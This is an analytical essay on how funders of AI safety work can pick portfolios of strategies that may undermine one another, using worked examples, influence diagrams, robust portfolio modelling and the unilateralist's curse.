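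Sudden effects cause a different problem. Suppose newspapers start to cover the protests once their budget reaches $100,000, and B's chance then drops. Every dollar below that threshold may look worthwhile. There may technically be no best budget, because any sum just below $100,000 is worse than one slightly closer to it. A funder loses almost nothing by stopping a dollar short, but has to know where the threshold is. Gupta proves that a best choice exists under mild conditions, mainly that the probabilities change smoothly with the decision.

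### Checking every portfolio

The simplest method is enumeration, which means calculating the value of every portfolio, discarding those that cost too much and keeping the best. Three strategies form eight portfolios, counting the empty one, and twenty form 1,048,576. A computer that checks a million portfolios per second would take about a second for twenty strategies, 18 minutes for thirty and more than 36,000 years for sixty. The number grows faster if grants can vary in size. Twenty strategies with four possible budgets each, including zero, form over a trillion portfolios.

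Analysts can avoid calculating each portfolio from scratch by using a quadratic model, which adds up solo values and pairwise interaction terms:

value = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ Iᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the funder backs strategy i and 0 otherwise, vᵢ is the strategy's solo value, and Iᵢⱼ is the interaction term for strategies i and j. In the example, the terms are −33 points for A and B, −6 for A and C, and −8 for B and C. The model's estimate for B and C is 40 + 20 − 8 = 52%, which is exact. Its estimate for all three strategies is 90 − 47 = 43%, which is 6.6 points too low because the model omits the three-way interaction.

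That error doesn't change the choice here, but it can produce impossible forecasts in larger portfolios. Ten independent strategies with a 30% chance each have solo values that sum to 300%. The model subtracts an overlap of 9 points for each of the 45 pairs, which gives a −105% chance that at least one strategy succeeds, when the true chance is 97%.

A better version adds up logarithms of the chance of failure. Independent strategies do not interact on this scale, so the pairwise terms represent only interference. This version gives the right answer for every combination of A, B and C, but it can give a wrong answer when several strategies harm the same one. For example, A multiplies B's chance of failure by 1.5, from 60% to 90%. A second strategy with the same effect would raise it to 135%, which is impossible.

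With either version, an analyst can replace each product xᵢxⱼ with a new variable that is 1 only if the funder backs both strategies. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, in which all the formulas are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Software for such programs can often rule out large groups of portfolios without checking each one.

### Programs in which decisions change the odds

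Stochastic programming is a broader method from operations research for making decisions under uncertainty. It is used to find the plan with the best expected result when some decisions come before the uncertain events and others after them. It usually treats the probabilities as fixed.

Hellemo, Barton and Tomasgard (2018), in *Decision-dependent probabilities in stochastic programs with recourse*, distinguish decisions that reveal information from decisions that change the probabilities of outcomes. Drilling a test well tells an oil company what a reservoir contains, while a drilling method that causes leaks between layers of rock can make some of the oil unrecoverable. For a funder, polling legislators is like drilling the test well, and a protest that makes them hostile is like causing the leak. Much of the research on "endogenous uncertainty" concerns the first kind of decision, such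 as when to develop gas fields whose size the company learns only by drilling. Those models do not capture interference because they assume that decisions leave the probabilities unchanged.

Hellemo and colleagues propose several models in which decisions change the probabilities. One mixes two or more sets of probabilities in proportions that depend on the decision. The funding example works this way. Giving A a quarter of its full budget weights B's old odds by three quarters and its new odds by one quarter, so B's chance becomes 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%. Such models are hard to solve because they multiply decisions by one another.

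The L-shaped method, a standard method for large stochastic programs, tries a decision, calculates its consequences and uses them to put an upper limit on the value of other decisions. If the probabilities are fixed, each limit applies to every possible decision. But if A interferes with B, a limit calculated when B has a 40% chance of success may be wrong for a portfolio that includes A. *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025) extends the method by tying each limit to the probabilities for which it holds, and reports that this works very well on large production planning problems.

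In the three-strategy example, B's chance of success has only two possible values, but real problems can have far more. Hewitt and Pantuso (2025) studied companies whose share of usable goods depends on which factory makes them and how many it makes, in *Production planning under demand and endogenous supply uncertainty*. The number of possible sets of probabilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so trying them one at a time soon becomes impractical.

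The benefit of this work may be modest. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Fatemi-Anaraki, Grunow and colleagues, 2026) models a manufacturer deciding which plants should make which products. In the model, making more products at one plant reduces its efficiency, and the country where a plant is located affects demand. In the paper's illustrative example, accounting for these effects improved the result by at most 3.2% over a design that ignored them. The gap between 37% and 52% in the three-strategy example is much larger, but that example uses invented figures with severe interference.

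If each strategy either succeeds or fails, twenty strategies have over a million possible combinations of outcomes. When one success is enough, an analyst can instead check the strategies in order and stop at the first success, which takes at most twenty checks. *Scenario Aggregation using Binary Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2017) uses diagrams of such checks to turn suitable problems into small mixed-integer linear programs. The method requires the strategies' successes to be independent. If public concern affects several strategies, an analyst could draw one diagram for each level of concern and average the results.

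### The example as an influence diagram

An influence diagram shows a problem's decisions, uncertain events and final value, with arrows for what depends on what. For A, B and C, it has three decisions (whether to fund each strategy), three uncertain events (whether each succeeds) and a value of 1 if at least one succeeds. Arrows run from each funding decision to that strategy's success, and from each success to the value. Interference adds an arrow from the decision to fund A to B's success; without it, the odds are fixed. A shared cause such as public concern would be a separate event with arrows to several successes, so the diagram distinguishes correlation from influence.

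Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira (2019), in *Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty*, developed a way to turn such a diagram into a mixed-integer linear program. For the three strategies, it works as follows:

1. List every path, meaning every combination of decisions and outcomes. Three decisions and three events, each with two possibilities, give 2⁶ = 64 paths.
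2. Calculate how likely the outcomes on each path are if the funder makes the decisions on it. If the funder backs only A and B, the chance that A fails and B succeeds is 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%.
3. Give each path a value of 1 if at least one strategy succeeds on it, and 0 otherwise.
4. Add variables for the decisions, and require every path that conflicts with them to have a probability of zero.
5. Add the budget limit, and let the software find the decisions with the highest expected value.

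These are the paths for two of the portfolios, leaving out those with zero probability:

| Outcome | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 3% | 8% |
| Only B succeeds | 7% | 32% |
| Only the other strategy succeeds | 27% | 12% |
| Neither succeeds | 63% | 48% |
| At least one succeeds | 37% | 52% |

The program chooses B and C, as enumeration did. The two methods are nearly the same for a single round of grants. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) replaces the path variables with variables for combinations of decisions and the events that inform them. A funder who decides on all three grants at once sees no outcomes beforehand, so the 64 path variables shrink to eight, one for each portfolio.

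The diagram is more useful when a funder can wait. Suppose the funder learns whether B succeeded before deciding on A. A can no longer affect B, so the arrow from A's funding to B's success disappears, and a new one runs from B's success to the decision about A. With $2 million, the funder can back B first and A only if B fails. The chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%, compared with 52% from B and C, and average spending is $1.6 million. This works only if B's result arrives while there is still time for A and B's failure does not make A harder.

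Decision Programming can also limit the probability of a bad outcome. If a failed attempt at A would do lasting damage, a funder could cap the chance of trying A and failing at 50%. That would rule out starting A alongside B, because A fails 70% of the time. The funder could still back A only after B has failed, since the chance of a failed attempt at A is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.

Paths multiply quickly as a problem grows. Salo and colleagues tested their method on measures that could each reduce a structure's chance of failure. Their faster version took an average of 0.35 seconds with five measures and almost 29 minutes with nine. In *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics*, Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues (2023) improved the formulation and, for harder problems, added a heuristic, a quick method that does not guarantee the best answer.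 Terho and colleagues tested a newer version on the problem of choosing which geological tests to run before drilling for oil. It handled seven tests in under two minutes on average, while the older versions they tried found no solution within an hour. With eight tests, the new version ran out of memory.

Grouping projects can limit the number of paths in the model. In one of Salo and colleagues' examples, a company chooses among technology projects that produce patents, which affect its competitiveness and then its market share. The paths contain ranges for the number of patents instead of individual projects, so adding candidate projects doesn't create more paths. An analyst could treat the shared channels from the previous section the same way, for instance by dividing public trust into low, medium and high. In both cases, the model ignores differences within each range.

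### Where picking the best next strategy fails

Many funders use a simpler rule called greedy selection. They choose the best single strategy, then add whichever one most improves on those already chosen, and repeat until the money runs out. The rule works for A, B and C. Funders who follow it choose B first and then C, because C adds 12 points and A would take away 3.

Now suppose the funder can afford two of D, E and F, whose solo chances are 45%, 40% and 35%. Funding D cuts the chances of E and F to 5% each. The greedy rule picks D first, and adding E or F then raises the chance that at least one succeeds by only 2.75 points, to 47.75%. Funding E and F instead would give 1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 61%.

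Screening projects individually has a similar weakness. Benaija and Kjiri, for example, first sort projects by value, risk and fit with the organisation's strategy, and consider interactions later. A funder who did this could discard F for its low chance of success on its own before noticing that it belongs to the best pair.

A classic theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value under these conditions:

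- An empty portfolio has a value of zero.
- Adding a strategy never lowers the total (monotonicity).
- Returns diminish as the portfolio grows (submodularity).
- The only limit is on the number of strategies, as when all of them cost the same.

Interference that does net harm breaks monotonicity. Adding D to E and F lowers the total from 61% to 50.4%, although returns still diminish in that example. The greedy choice there achieves 78% of the best value, but the result can be far worse. Suppose a funder can make ten grants. One strategy has an 11% chance of success and reduces the chances of all the others to zero, and ten others have a 10% chance each. A funder following the greedy rule picks the first strategy and can't raise the total above 11%, while the other ten together would give 65%.

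Interference can break submodularity too. Adding A to B lowers the chance of success by 3 points, but adding A to B and C lowers it by only 2.4, because C sometimes succeeds when A's interference makes B fail. The guarantee may still hold if the interference is milder. If A cut B's chance only to 20%, the example with A, B and C would meet all the conditions.

A funder can often repair a greedy choice by trying swaps. Replacing D with F raises the total from 47.75% to 61%. But swapping one strategy at a time can still miss a better portfolio. Suppose a funder backs two protest groups, each with a 30% chance of success, and could instead back two laboratory partnerships with a 40% chance each. Either protest group would reduce both partnerships' chances to zero. The two groups together have a 51% chance and the two partnerships 64%, but one of each has only 30%, so the funder would have to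 replace both groups at once. Terho and colleagues describe a similar limit in Hugin, a program for influence diagrams. By default, it stops when no change to a single decision rule improves the plan, so in some problems it can miss the best one. Starting the search from several very different portfolios reduces this risk.

### Precise answers from rough estimates

A computer can quickly evaluate a million portfolios of twenty strategies, but it needs each strategy's chance of success on its own and up to 380 figures for how one strategy affects another. Most of these figures will be rough, and an optimizer tends to choose portfolios whose estimates are too high.

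For example, suppose ten independent strategies each have a true chance of 30%, and the estimates have a typical error of five percentage points. The two highest estimates will be about 38% and 35%. A funder who picks those two strategies will expect almost a 60% chance of at least one success, but the real chance is 51%, the same as for any other pair. If the influences are also estimated, the optimizer will favour combinations whose interference the experts underestimated. Searching more portfolios makes the problem worse, because there are more chances for an error to determine which portfolio is chosen.

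It is often more useful to ask how wrong a figure would have to be to change the decision. B and C are a better pair than A and B if A lowers B's chance below about 31%. A funder who is sure that it does doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 20%. Near the threshold, choosing the wrong pair makes little difference. If A cut B's chance only to 30%, A and B would give 51%, one point less than B and C.

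A funder can also ask for the next-best portfolios. Terho and colleagues explain that an analyst can find the second-best portfolio by excluding the best one and solving the problem again, and can repeat this as often as needed. If the first twenty portfolios are within a point of each other, their ranking means little, and the funder could reasonably choose the one that depends least on untested estimates of interference.

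## Choosing when help and harm cannot be told apart

In the examples so far, the funder knew that A harmed B and was unsure only by how much. Sometimes the funder doesn't know whether one strategy helps or harms another, which is called sign uncertainty. Suppose governments restricted the most powerful AI systems to a few closely supervised projects. That could make the systems easier to control, but it could also help whoever runs the projects to seize power, which other people worried about AI are trying to prevent.

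A similar case comes up in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025. The host, Rob Wiblin, described researchers who hope the United States and China will not race because each fears the other has tampered with its models. If they are right, protecting models from sabotage would remove a reason for restraint. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thought this possible, but he also thought countries afraid of sabotage might race anyway because each would expect the other to take the risk.

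### Karnofsky's even odds

Wiblin then asked how sure anyone working on AI safety can be that a project does more good than harm, and whether the odds are at least 60/40 or more like 51/49. Karnofsky answered that they were "worse than 51/49" and would get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount, as people took more considerations into account. A new alignment technique, for instance, might draw researchers away from a better one or convince people that the problem is solved. He thought AI was especially prone to this because people disagree about what would help, so almost any project works against someone else's, whereas in global health nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases.

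The forum post *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* opens with Karnofsky's remark and lists eight kinds of possible harm, including activism that polarises people and safety work that speeds up AI development. Its author is a little more optimistic and thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far. The author says this estimate could easily change.

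In the interview, Karnofsky was judging one person's or one project's effect on the future over billions of years. He said that malaria nets would also be close to 50/50 by that standard, and that 60/40 is more reasonable for someone with narrower aims. He also agreed that doing much more of everything would probably have better odds than 51/49, because separate errors partly cancel out. If 100 independent projects each have a 51% chance of doing good and otherwise do equal harm, they have about a 54% chance of doing good overall. With 10,000 projects, the chance is about 98%. The errors cancel much less if the projects share a mistaken assumption.

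His figure is an experienced grantmaker's judgement and is not based on data. It is also about a project's total effect on the world, so a funder should not use it as the chance that one strategy harms another.

### Expected value and regret

Return to the three strategies that cost $1 million each, and change one number. A now either raises B's chance of success from 40% to 50% or cuts it to 10%, and the funder doesn't know which. With $2 million to spend, these are the possible results:

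| Portfolio | If A helps B | If A harms B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65% | 37% | 15 points |
| B and C | 52% | 52% | 13 points |
| A and C | 44% | 44% | 21 points |

If h is the probability that A harms B, the expected chance of success with A and B is 65 − 28h percent. This is higher than the 52% chance with B and C only if h is below 13/28, or about 46%. A funder who thinks help and harm are equally likely expects a 51% chance with A and B, and so should choose B and C.

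Uncertainty about whether A helps or harms B adds no further consideration for a funder who has to decide now and cares only about the expected chance of success. That funder needs only B's average chance with A under way, which is 31% when h is 46%. This is the same threshold as when the funder knew the direction of the effect. The uncertainty matters more to a funder who can't name a probability, or who can learn more or wait.

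A funder who can't put a probability on whether A helps or harms B can compare portfolios by regret, the gap between a portfolio's result and the best result any portfolio would have had in the same circumstances. If A harms B, a funder who chose A and B gets 37% and could have had 52%, a regret of 15 points. If A helps B, a funder who chose B and C gets 52% and could have had 65%, a regret of 13 points. Under the minimax regret rule, the funder chooses the portfolio whose largest regret is smallest, which is B and C.

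When two portfolios compete and there are two possibilities, the rule always picks the portfolio that would win at even odds, even though it seems to avoid probabilities. It therefore ignores any good reason to think that A probably helps. The choice also depends on the most extreme cases the analyst allows. If A could raise B's chance to 55% instead of 50%, A and B would reach 68.5%. The largest regret from choosing B and C would rise to 16.5 points, and the rule would favour A and B.

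### What it is worth to learn the sign

Suppose the funder could find out whether A helps or harms B before spending anything. They would choose A and B if A helps, and B and C if A harms. If help and harm are equally likely, this gives an average of (65 + 52)/2 = 58.5%, which is 6.5 percentage points higher than the 52% from the best choice without the information.

The value of learning the sign depends on how likely it is to change the decision. If the chance of harm is only 20%, the funder would back A and B without this information, and having it adds 3 points. It adds the most, about 7 points, when the chance of harm is 46% and the portfolios are tied.

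Real evidence is less reliable. In the earlier example of protests and briefings, an experiment with 250 legislators would get the sign of the interaction wrong about a quarter of the time. Suppose a study of A and B has that same error rate whether A helps or harms, and that help and harm are equally likely beforehand. If the study finds that A helps, the chance of harm drops to 25% and A and B are worth 58%, six points more than B and C. This result occurs half the time, so the study adds 3 points on average. A study too small to publish in a journal can therefore still be worth running. But a study that is right less than about 54% of the time is useless here, because the funder would choose B and C whatever the result.

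A trial of A can also do some of the harm the funder wants to avoid. Legislators who resent a single protest may remember it long after the trial is over. Asking their staff how they would react is safer, though people often predict their own reactions badly.

### Testing portfolios against many futures

With several unknowns, a table of every possibility soon becomes unreadable. Robust decision making, a method developed largely at the RAND Corporation, uses computers to search for a plan that does reasonably well across many possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present it as an alternative to planning for a single best estimate. It works like this:

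1. The analyst and the people affected agree on the available actions, the uncertain factors, a model that connects them and the measures of success.
2. A computer calculates how each plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, without treating any of them as the most likely.
3. Software searches the results for simple descriptions of the futures in which a plan fails.
4. The participants compare what each plan costs and how much regret it risks.
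5. They use the failures to design better plans, often with early actions and conditions that trigger later ones, and test those too.

In the funding example, suppose B's chance with A under way is between 10% and 50%, and C's chance is between 10% and 30%. Calculating every combination shows that A and B do better when B's chance with A under way is above 23% if C's chance is 10%, and above 40% if C's chance is 30%. The funder can use these results to tell when A is a mistake, and checking C's prospects could also settle the choice.

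The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), the bureau began exploring such techniques in its 2012 study of the river's supply and demand. That study simulated the system up to 2060 in 23,508 futures with different combinations of river flows, water demands and operating rules. The states on the lower river were in danger if the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. These conditions were simple enough for officials to monitor.

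The study then tested four portfolios of measures such as conservation, water recycling and desalination. The model added measures one at a time when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set limits. In futures with declining supply, the two portfolios that best protected Lake Mead, a major reservoir, cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A portfolio that gave priority to the environment protected the lake less well but cost at most $5.25 billion a year. The states and the bureau went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret. But in many of the futures, none of the portfolios was enough.

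The study helped seven states with competing interests agree on where to start, but it can't show that they manage the river better than they would have with ordinary forecasts. The states' problem was also easier than a funder's in one respect, because recycling water may be needlessly expensive in a wet decade but does not make the river drier. An extra measure in a funder's portfolio may cause the failure it was meant to prevent, so adding more of everything is not a safe precaution.

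Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive for problems like climate change. But someone still has to choose the range of futures to consider, and in the minimax regret example, a small change to one end of that range can reverse the advice.

### Finding the choices that are already safe

A funder may not need to settle every doubt before making the first grant. Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2007), in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*, developed a method for identifying projects that belong in the portfolio whatever the uncertain figures turn out to be. An extension, described by Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2008), in *Robust Portfolio Modeling with Incomplete Cost Information and Project Interdependencies*, covers projects that affect one another. Robust portfolio modelling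 has these steps:

1. Give each uncertain figure a range instead of a single value.
2. List the portfolios that the budget allows and discard the dominated ones. A portfolio is dominated if another does at least as well for every value in the ranges and better for some.
3. Calculate each project's core index, the share of the remaining portfolios that include it.
4. Accept projects with an index of 100% and reject those with an index of zero.
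5. Gather more information about the projects in between, narrow the ranges and repeat.

In the funding example, b is between 10% and 50%. Funding B with C dominates funding A with C, because it gives 52% rather than 44% whatever b is. It also dominates funding any strategy on its own. The two remaining portfolios are A with B, which can reach 65%, and B with C, which never gives less than 52%. B is in both, so its core index is 100%, while A and C have 50% each. The funder can give B its money today and keep the second million until they know more about A. A drops out if they learn that b is at most 30%, and C drops out if they learn that it is at least 32%.

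A's core index of 50% means that A is in one of the two remaining portfolios. It does not measure how likely A is to be a good choice.

Two experts who disagree about A's effect could still agree to fund B. In *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation*, Liesiö (2008) describes this as one of the method's benefits because an organisation can include everyone's view in the ranges and negotiate only about the projects still in doubt.

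The ranges can also apply to probabilities. *Scenario-based portfolio selection of investment projects with incomplete probability and utility information* (Liesiö and Salo, 2012) compares portfolios across scenarios whose probabilities are only partly known. Suppose the funder knows only that A is more likely to help B than harm it. The expected result from A and B is then between 51% and 65%, so neither this portfolio nor B and C dominates the other. If the funder is sure that the chance of harm is below 40%, the expected result from A and B is at least 53.8%. A and B then dominate B and C, and the funder can choose between them without knowing the exact probability.

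Finland's road administration used the method to choose which bridges to repair. Each district has hundreds of bridges, and officials judged repairs by several criteria, including the damage to the bridge, the traffic it carries and its exposure to road salt. They were unsure how much weight each criterion deserved, so they gave ranges. Mild and Salo's *Applications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis at the Finnish Road Administration* gives an example in which four of 18 bridges have a core index of 100%, seven have zero and seven are in between. One of the four certain choices was the most expensive repair on the list.

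Mild and Salo found that the results matched the managers' own plans better than systems that used a single criterion. This suggests that the method captures what experienced managers care about, but not that it leads to better bridges. In an earlier conference paper, *Supporting Road Asset Management with Portfolio Decision Analysis* (2006), Mild and Salo reported that the managers particularly liked being able to give incomplete information about their preferences. *Selecting infrastructure maintenance projects with Robust Portfolio Modeling* (2015) describes the task as choosing dozens of projects from hundreds of candidates. That is a much larger choice than most funders of AI safety face, but it is simpler in one way, because repairing one bridge does not usually damage another.

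### Putting the vulnerable strategy first

A funder can sometimes act without knowing whether A helps or harms B, by delaying A until B has finished. As in the influence-diagram example, the pair then regains its fixed-odds chance of 58%, provided that A can't undo B's result.

| Plan | If A helps B | If A harms B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 65% | 37% | 51% |
| B and C together | 52% | 52% | 52% |
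| B first, then A | 58% | 58% | 58% |

Sequencing does almost as well as learning in advance whether A helps or harms and then starting two strategies at once, which averaged 58.5%. It is better than starting A and B together unless the chance of harm is below 25%. Sequencing gives up any help A might have offered, so a funder who knew the sign could do better, averaging 61.5% by starting both together if A helps and waiting if A harms.

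The order matters because A may harm B. Starting with A would work only if its effects on B ended when A did, but hostility often outlasts the campaign that provoked it.

If the funder starts A only when B has failed, A has no success to undo. But A may go ahead even after B succeeds because its backers want it for other reasons, so B's success has to be hard for A to reverse. If A has a probability r of undoing B's success, the pair's chance of success is 58 − 28r percent, and waiting is worse than backing B and C at once when r is above about 21%.

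Some successes are much easier to undo than others. A federal law is hard to repeal because repeal, like passage, usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump could rescind Biden's executive order on AI without Congress, and Anthropic needed no one else's approval to drop its pledge to pause. Even a law may not be secure before its main duties take effect, as the European Union's plans to delay parts of its AI Act showed. No voting rule protects a norm, so it is likely to last only if breaking it would hurt the company, for instance because customers insist on outside tests or employees would resign if the tests stopped.

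A law can also leave the important decisions for later. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky warned against assuming that giving governments more options is harmless, because nobody knows who will be in power or how they will use those options. A law that lets a regulator halt dangerous training runs does not guarantee lasting protection if the next regulator can decide never to use the power. A fixed rule is more secure, but it may become outdated as the technology changes.

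Waiting to start A until B has finished risks leaving A too late, perhaps because a dangerous system already exists. If the probability of this is d, the chance of success from waiting falls to 58 − 18d percent, so B and C are better if d is above one third. The funder should be less willing to wait if A interferes only mildly with B. If A would cut B's chance only to 35%, starting both at once gives 54.5%, which is better than waiting if d is above about 19%. But if A would cut B's chance to 10%, waiting is better than starting both whatever d is, since B alone gives 40% and the pair only 37%.

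### Does this reasoning lead to paralysis?

Even if almost any project might do harm, a cautious funder's best choice is not always to do nothing. In the three-strategy example, only A's effect on B is in doubt, so the funder can still back B and C. This gives a 52% chance of success whatever effect A would have had on B, compared with zero if the funder spends nothing.

The objection is harder to answer if it is uncertain whether each strategy helps or harms, as Karnofsky believes. Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness, and Hilary Greaves separates two kinds. In the first, which she calls simple cluelessness, a person has no reason to expect one unforeseeable effect more than its opposite. For example, helping a stranger across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a tyrant's birth or prevent it. The person can treat these possibilities as cancelling out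 and decide based on the effects they can foresee.

In complex cluelessness, specific reasons exist on both sides, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Safety researchers who join an AI company may lend it undeserved credibility, or they may later issue warnings that only insiders can give. It would be arbitrary to assume that these effects cancel. A funder might be able to say only that the chance of harm is between 30% and 60%. The expected result from A and B is then between 48.2% and 56.6%, so it could be above or below 52%.

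One reply is that a choice is permissible if it is best for at least one probability in the range. This lets the funder choose either portfolio but gives no guidance on which. Robust portfolio modelling also offers no way to choose when two portfolios remain. The funder can then consider other factors, such as which choice would be easier to reverse.

Another reply is that doing nothing could also help or harm. A funder who stays out leaves decisions to people with other aims, and the long-run effects of that are as hard to foresee as those of a grant. If so, inaction isn't neutral, but this doesn't show that acting is better.

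A funder who counts harm and benefit equally can act on very small advantages. If a project has a 51% chance of doing good and otherwise does equal harm, its expected value is 2% of the good it would do if it worked. That can still be large if the stakes are as high as Karnofsky thinks, and he chose to keep working on AI. Many people, however, think it worse to cause harm than to fail to provide an equal benefit. If they give harm even 5% more weight, the same project becomes unacceptable, because 0.49 × 1.05 is more than 0.51. If the odds were 60/40, they would refuse only if they gave harm more than one and a half times the weight of benefit. People who hold this view and accept Karnofsky's odds therefore risk paralysis, and they have the most to gain from finding projects with narrower, more predictable effects.

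Funders can also make the opposite mistake and treat doubt as permission to carry on as before. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* warns that overconfidence in the field can produce a bias towards action. Evidence about whether a grant would help or harm is most valuable when the two are about equally likely, so a funder who believes Karnofsky should be unusually willing to pay for that evidence before making an irreversible grant.

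## When no one controls the whole portfolio

An investor who finds that two holdings reduce each other's returns can sell one of them. Nobody can do that for AI safety as a whole, because separate funders, companies and campaign groups choose the strategies, and none of them can make the others drop a strategy.

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, comes closest to controlling the whole portfolio. *AI safety funder bulletin* roughly estimates that it gave $400 million of the about $550 million that the listed funders donated to AI safety in 2025. A funder that large has a reason to stop its grantees from harming one another, since it funds both sides. But it can't cancel a protest that someone else funds or a government's export controls.

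### Interference as an external cost

Economists call a harm an external cost if it falls on people other than those who cause it, such as factory smoke dirtying the neighbours' washing. Interference is often an external cost. In the earlier example, backers who judge A by its own results see a 30% chance of success. They don't see the damage to B, or that adding A has lowered the chance of at least one success from 40% to 37%.

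If each group can lower the other's chances, both can end up worse off by trying to improve their own. Suppose two campaigns each have a 30% chance of success, and each could adopt harsher tactics that raise its own chance by 5 points and lower the other's by 10.

| | Each campaign's chance | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts them | 30% and 30% | 51% |
| One adopts them | 35% and 20% | 48% |
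| Both adopt them | 25% and 25% | 44% |

A campaign that cares only about its own success gains 5 points from the harsher tactics whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt them and end up worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The problem disappears if each campaign cares about the joint chance of success, because every switch to harsher tactics lowers it. Funders make the problem worse when they reward a campaign for its own press coverage or membership without checking how other campaigns fared.

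### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that even people who want only the common good will carry out too many harmful projects if they disagree about what will help and any one of them can act alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought it a good idea, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

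In their model, N people each estimate a project's value with some random error and go ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five funders judge a harmful project independently and each has a 20% chance of wrongly backing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten funders it is 89%. None of them needs to be selfish or biased, and their average estimate may be accurate, but the most optimistic funder decides whether the project goes ahead. The problem is worse when it is unclear whether a project helps or harms, because each funder's chance of error may then be close to one half. At one half, at least one of the five would back a harmful project 97% of the time.

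The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project, much as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Suppose the five funders also recognise a good project 80% of the time and make their errors independently.

| Who decides | A harmful project goes ahead | A good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can go ahead | 67% | Almost 100% |
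| One chosen funder | 20% | 80% |
| A majority | 6% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, starting with sharing evidence and reasoning. That may settle the disagreement, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

A funder can also set a higher bar for acting alone. Their decision changes the outcome only if everyone else has declined, so they should ask what the project is worth in that case. If half of all projects are good, a funder in the example above who likes a project should think it 80% likely to be good. That probability drops to 50% if they learn that one other funder has examined and rejected the project, and to 1.5% if all four others have. But a refusal is evidence against a project only if the other funder judged it harmful, and funders also turn down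 good projects because they lack money or staff.

The remaining remedy is for people to defer in what they do while keeping their own opinions. They can follow existing laws, the result of a majority vote, or their best guess at how such a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

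Someone still has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have prepared to carry it out. If only the funders of protests voted on whether to hold one, the vote would exclude the people running laboratory partnerships that the protest could harm.

### When deference suppresses good ideas

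Deference would also have stopped some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and reply that people may remember unilateral successes more readily than failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have done some good by offsetting that pressure.

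The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defy a group can still lose friends, funding and promotions, and that a norm of conformity would add to this pressure. One commenter points out that a majority means little if its members all took their opinion from the same authority. If three of the five funders rely on one adviser, a majority vote lets a harmful project through 20% of the time instead of 6%. AI safety is open to this problem because its largest funder also advises more than 20 other donors.

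In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that some people warned his campaign group, ControlAI, of "downside risks" and told it to focus on current issues instead. The group went ahead, and he says that in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom supported its campaign on binding regulation and extinction risk. He concludes that the doubters were wrong. He is right if they thought lawmakers would not listen, but a group's count of its own supporters would not show whether it had harmed others, for example by making it harder for a policy institute to get meetings.

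Fear of doing harm can also keep people and money away from a whole kind of strategy. According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, the governance side of AI safety employs three times as many people in research as in advocacy. The post explains that failed research usually just wastes effort, while failed advocacy can turn AI into a partisan issue or lock in bad rules. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports 3.6 researchers per advocate in US AI safety and criticises many organisations for censoring themselves. These ratios don't show whether the caution is excessive, because they would be the same whether funders were avoiding real damage or only avoiding blame.

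Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that people should defer to others only when nothing else would catch their mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. He thought more care was needed when a technology is new, regulation is weak or there is a small chance of disaster, and that all three apply to future AI. On this view, an AI safety group can hand out leaflets without asking anyone, but it should at least talk to the other groups before doing something that could turn a government against all of them for years.

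### Shared plans, divided work and bargains

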